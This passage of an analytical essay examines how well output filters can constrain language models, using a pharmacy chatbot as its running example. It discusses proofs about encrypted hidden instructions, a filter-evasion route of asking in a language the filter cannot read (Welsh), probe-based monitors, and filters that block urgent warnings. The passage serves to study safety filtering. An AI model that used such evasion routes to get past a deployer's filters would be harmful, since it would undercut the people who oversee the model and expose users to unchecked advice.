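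The results about prompts also do not show that output filters fail. The constructed model decrypts the hidden instruction, then answers as if someone had asked openly. If the instruction was to state the dose for a six-year-old, the reply states it in plain words, which an output filter can check.

The result about outputs holds only when no efficient program can detect the harm. Ball and colleagues say that output filters are trivial to build when harm is easy to judge. Whether a dose is harmful is not quite that easy to judge, but a parent has to understand the dose to use it, so its meaning can't depend on a puzzle that no efficient filter can solve. The result is more relevant to outputs whose consequences are hard to foresee, such as Ball and colleagues' example of a business plan that cuts costs by subtly recommending the exclusion of certain clients. A filter could well miss that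 recommendation, but the proof doesn't show that it would, because the harmful outputs in the proof are texts containing encrypted messages.

Their conclusion is therefore sound as a claim about guarantees, since no efficient external filter works for every possible model. An external filter can still work well on actual models. Redwood's injury filter used only the text and reduced failures about 800-fold on ordinary stories. The proofs also don't show that access to the internals is enough. Anthropic's probe reads the model's activations, so the theorems don't cover it, but nobody has proved that it catches everything. VALID and consensus sampling do have proofs, but they reject some acceptable responses or sometimes give no answer.

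A filter that understands less than the model does can miss replies that break the rules. If the pharmacy uses a small filter that reads only English, and the model also knows Welsh, a customer can ask for a dose in Welsh and get the answer in Welsh, without using any cryptography. The pharmacy could use a filter that understands every language the model can write, or reject all replies that are not in English.

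### An exact filter for the wrong rule

Suppose the pharmacy had a filter that blocked every reply containing a dose and no others. A parent writes that their six-year-old has already had five spoonfuls of ibuprofen syrup today, and asks whether one more would be all right. The parent needs to hear something like "No, five spoonfuls is already over the daily limit". That reply identifies an amount that is too much, so it counts as a dose under the pharmacy's rule and the filter blocks it. The parent is told instead to ask a pharmacist, who may not be there until morning.

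Testing would not reveal the problem, because the labellers would correctly mark the warning as forbidden. Blocking it would then raise neither the miss rate nor the false-alarm rate. The rule can also allow harmful responses. "A fever like that is nothing to worry about" passes the filter because it contains no dose, but it could lead a parent to keep a seriously ill child at home.

Amer and colleagues argue that a safety assessment must include the harm a filter does by withholding text. They give no example of a filter causing such harm, so this is an argument about what could happen. They also consider a guarantee that the filter blocks all forbidden text and passes every permitted text that someone might urgently need. If any permitted text could be the one needed, the filter has to be exact, which is impossible when the rule is undecidable and the model can write anything. The theorem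 doesn't rule out a weaker guarantee that at least one adequate reply to each urgent need gets through. The pharmacy could provide that by adding a sentence to its fixed message: "If a child may have had too much medicine, call the emergency services now."

Changing the rule is harder. "Never state a dose, except to warn that an amount is too much" is closer to what the pharmacy wants, but the filter would then have to distinguish warnings from advice, and some replies are both. A parent who reads "Six spoonfuls would be too much" may infer that five are fine. A rule that better fits the pharmacy's purpose may be harder to enforce reliably, so the pharmacy has to choose between errors in the rule and errors in its enforcement.

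Pharmacists who read only the accepted replies will never see a warning that the filter blocked. They should also read a sample of the rejected replies, and at least one of the pharmacists needs the authority to change the rule.
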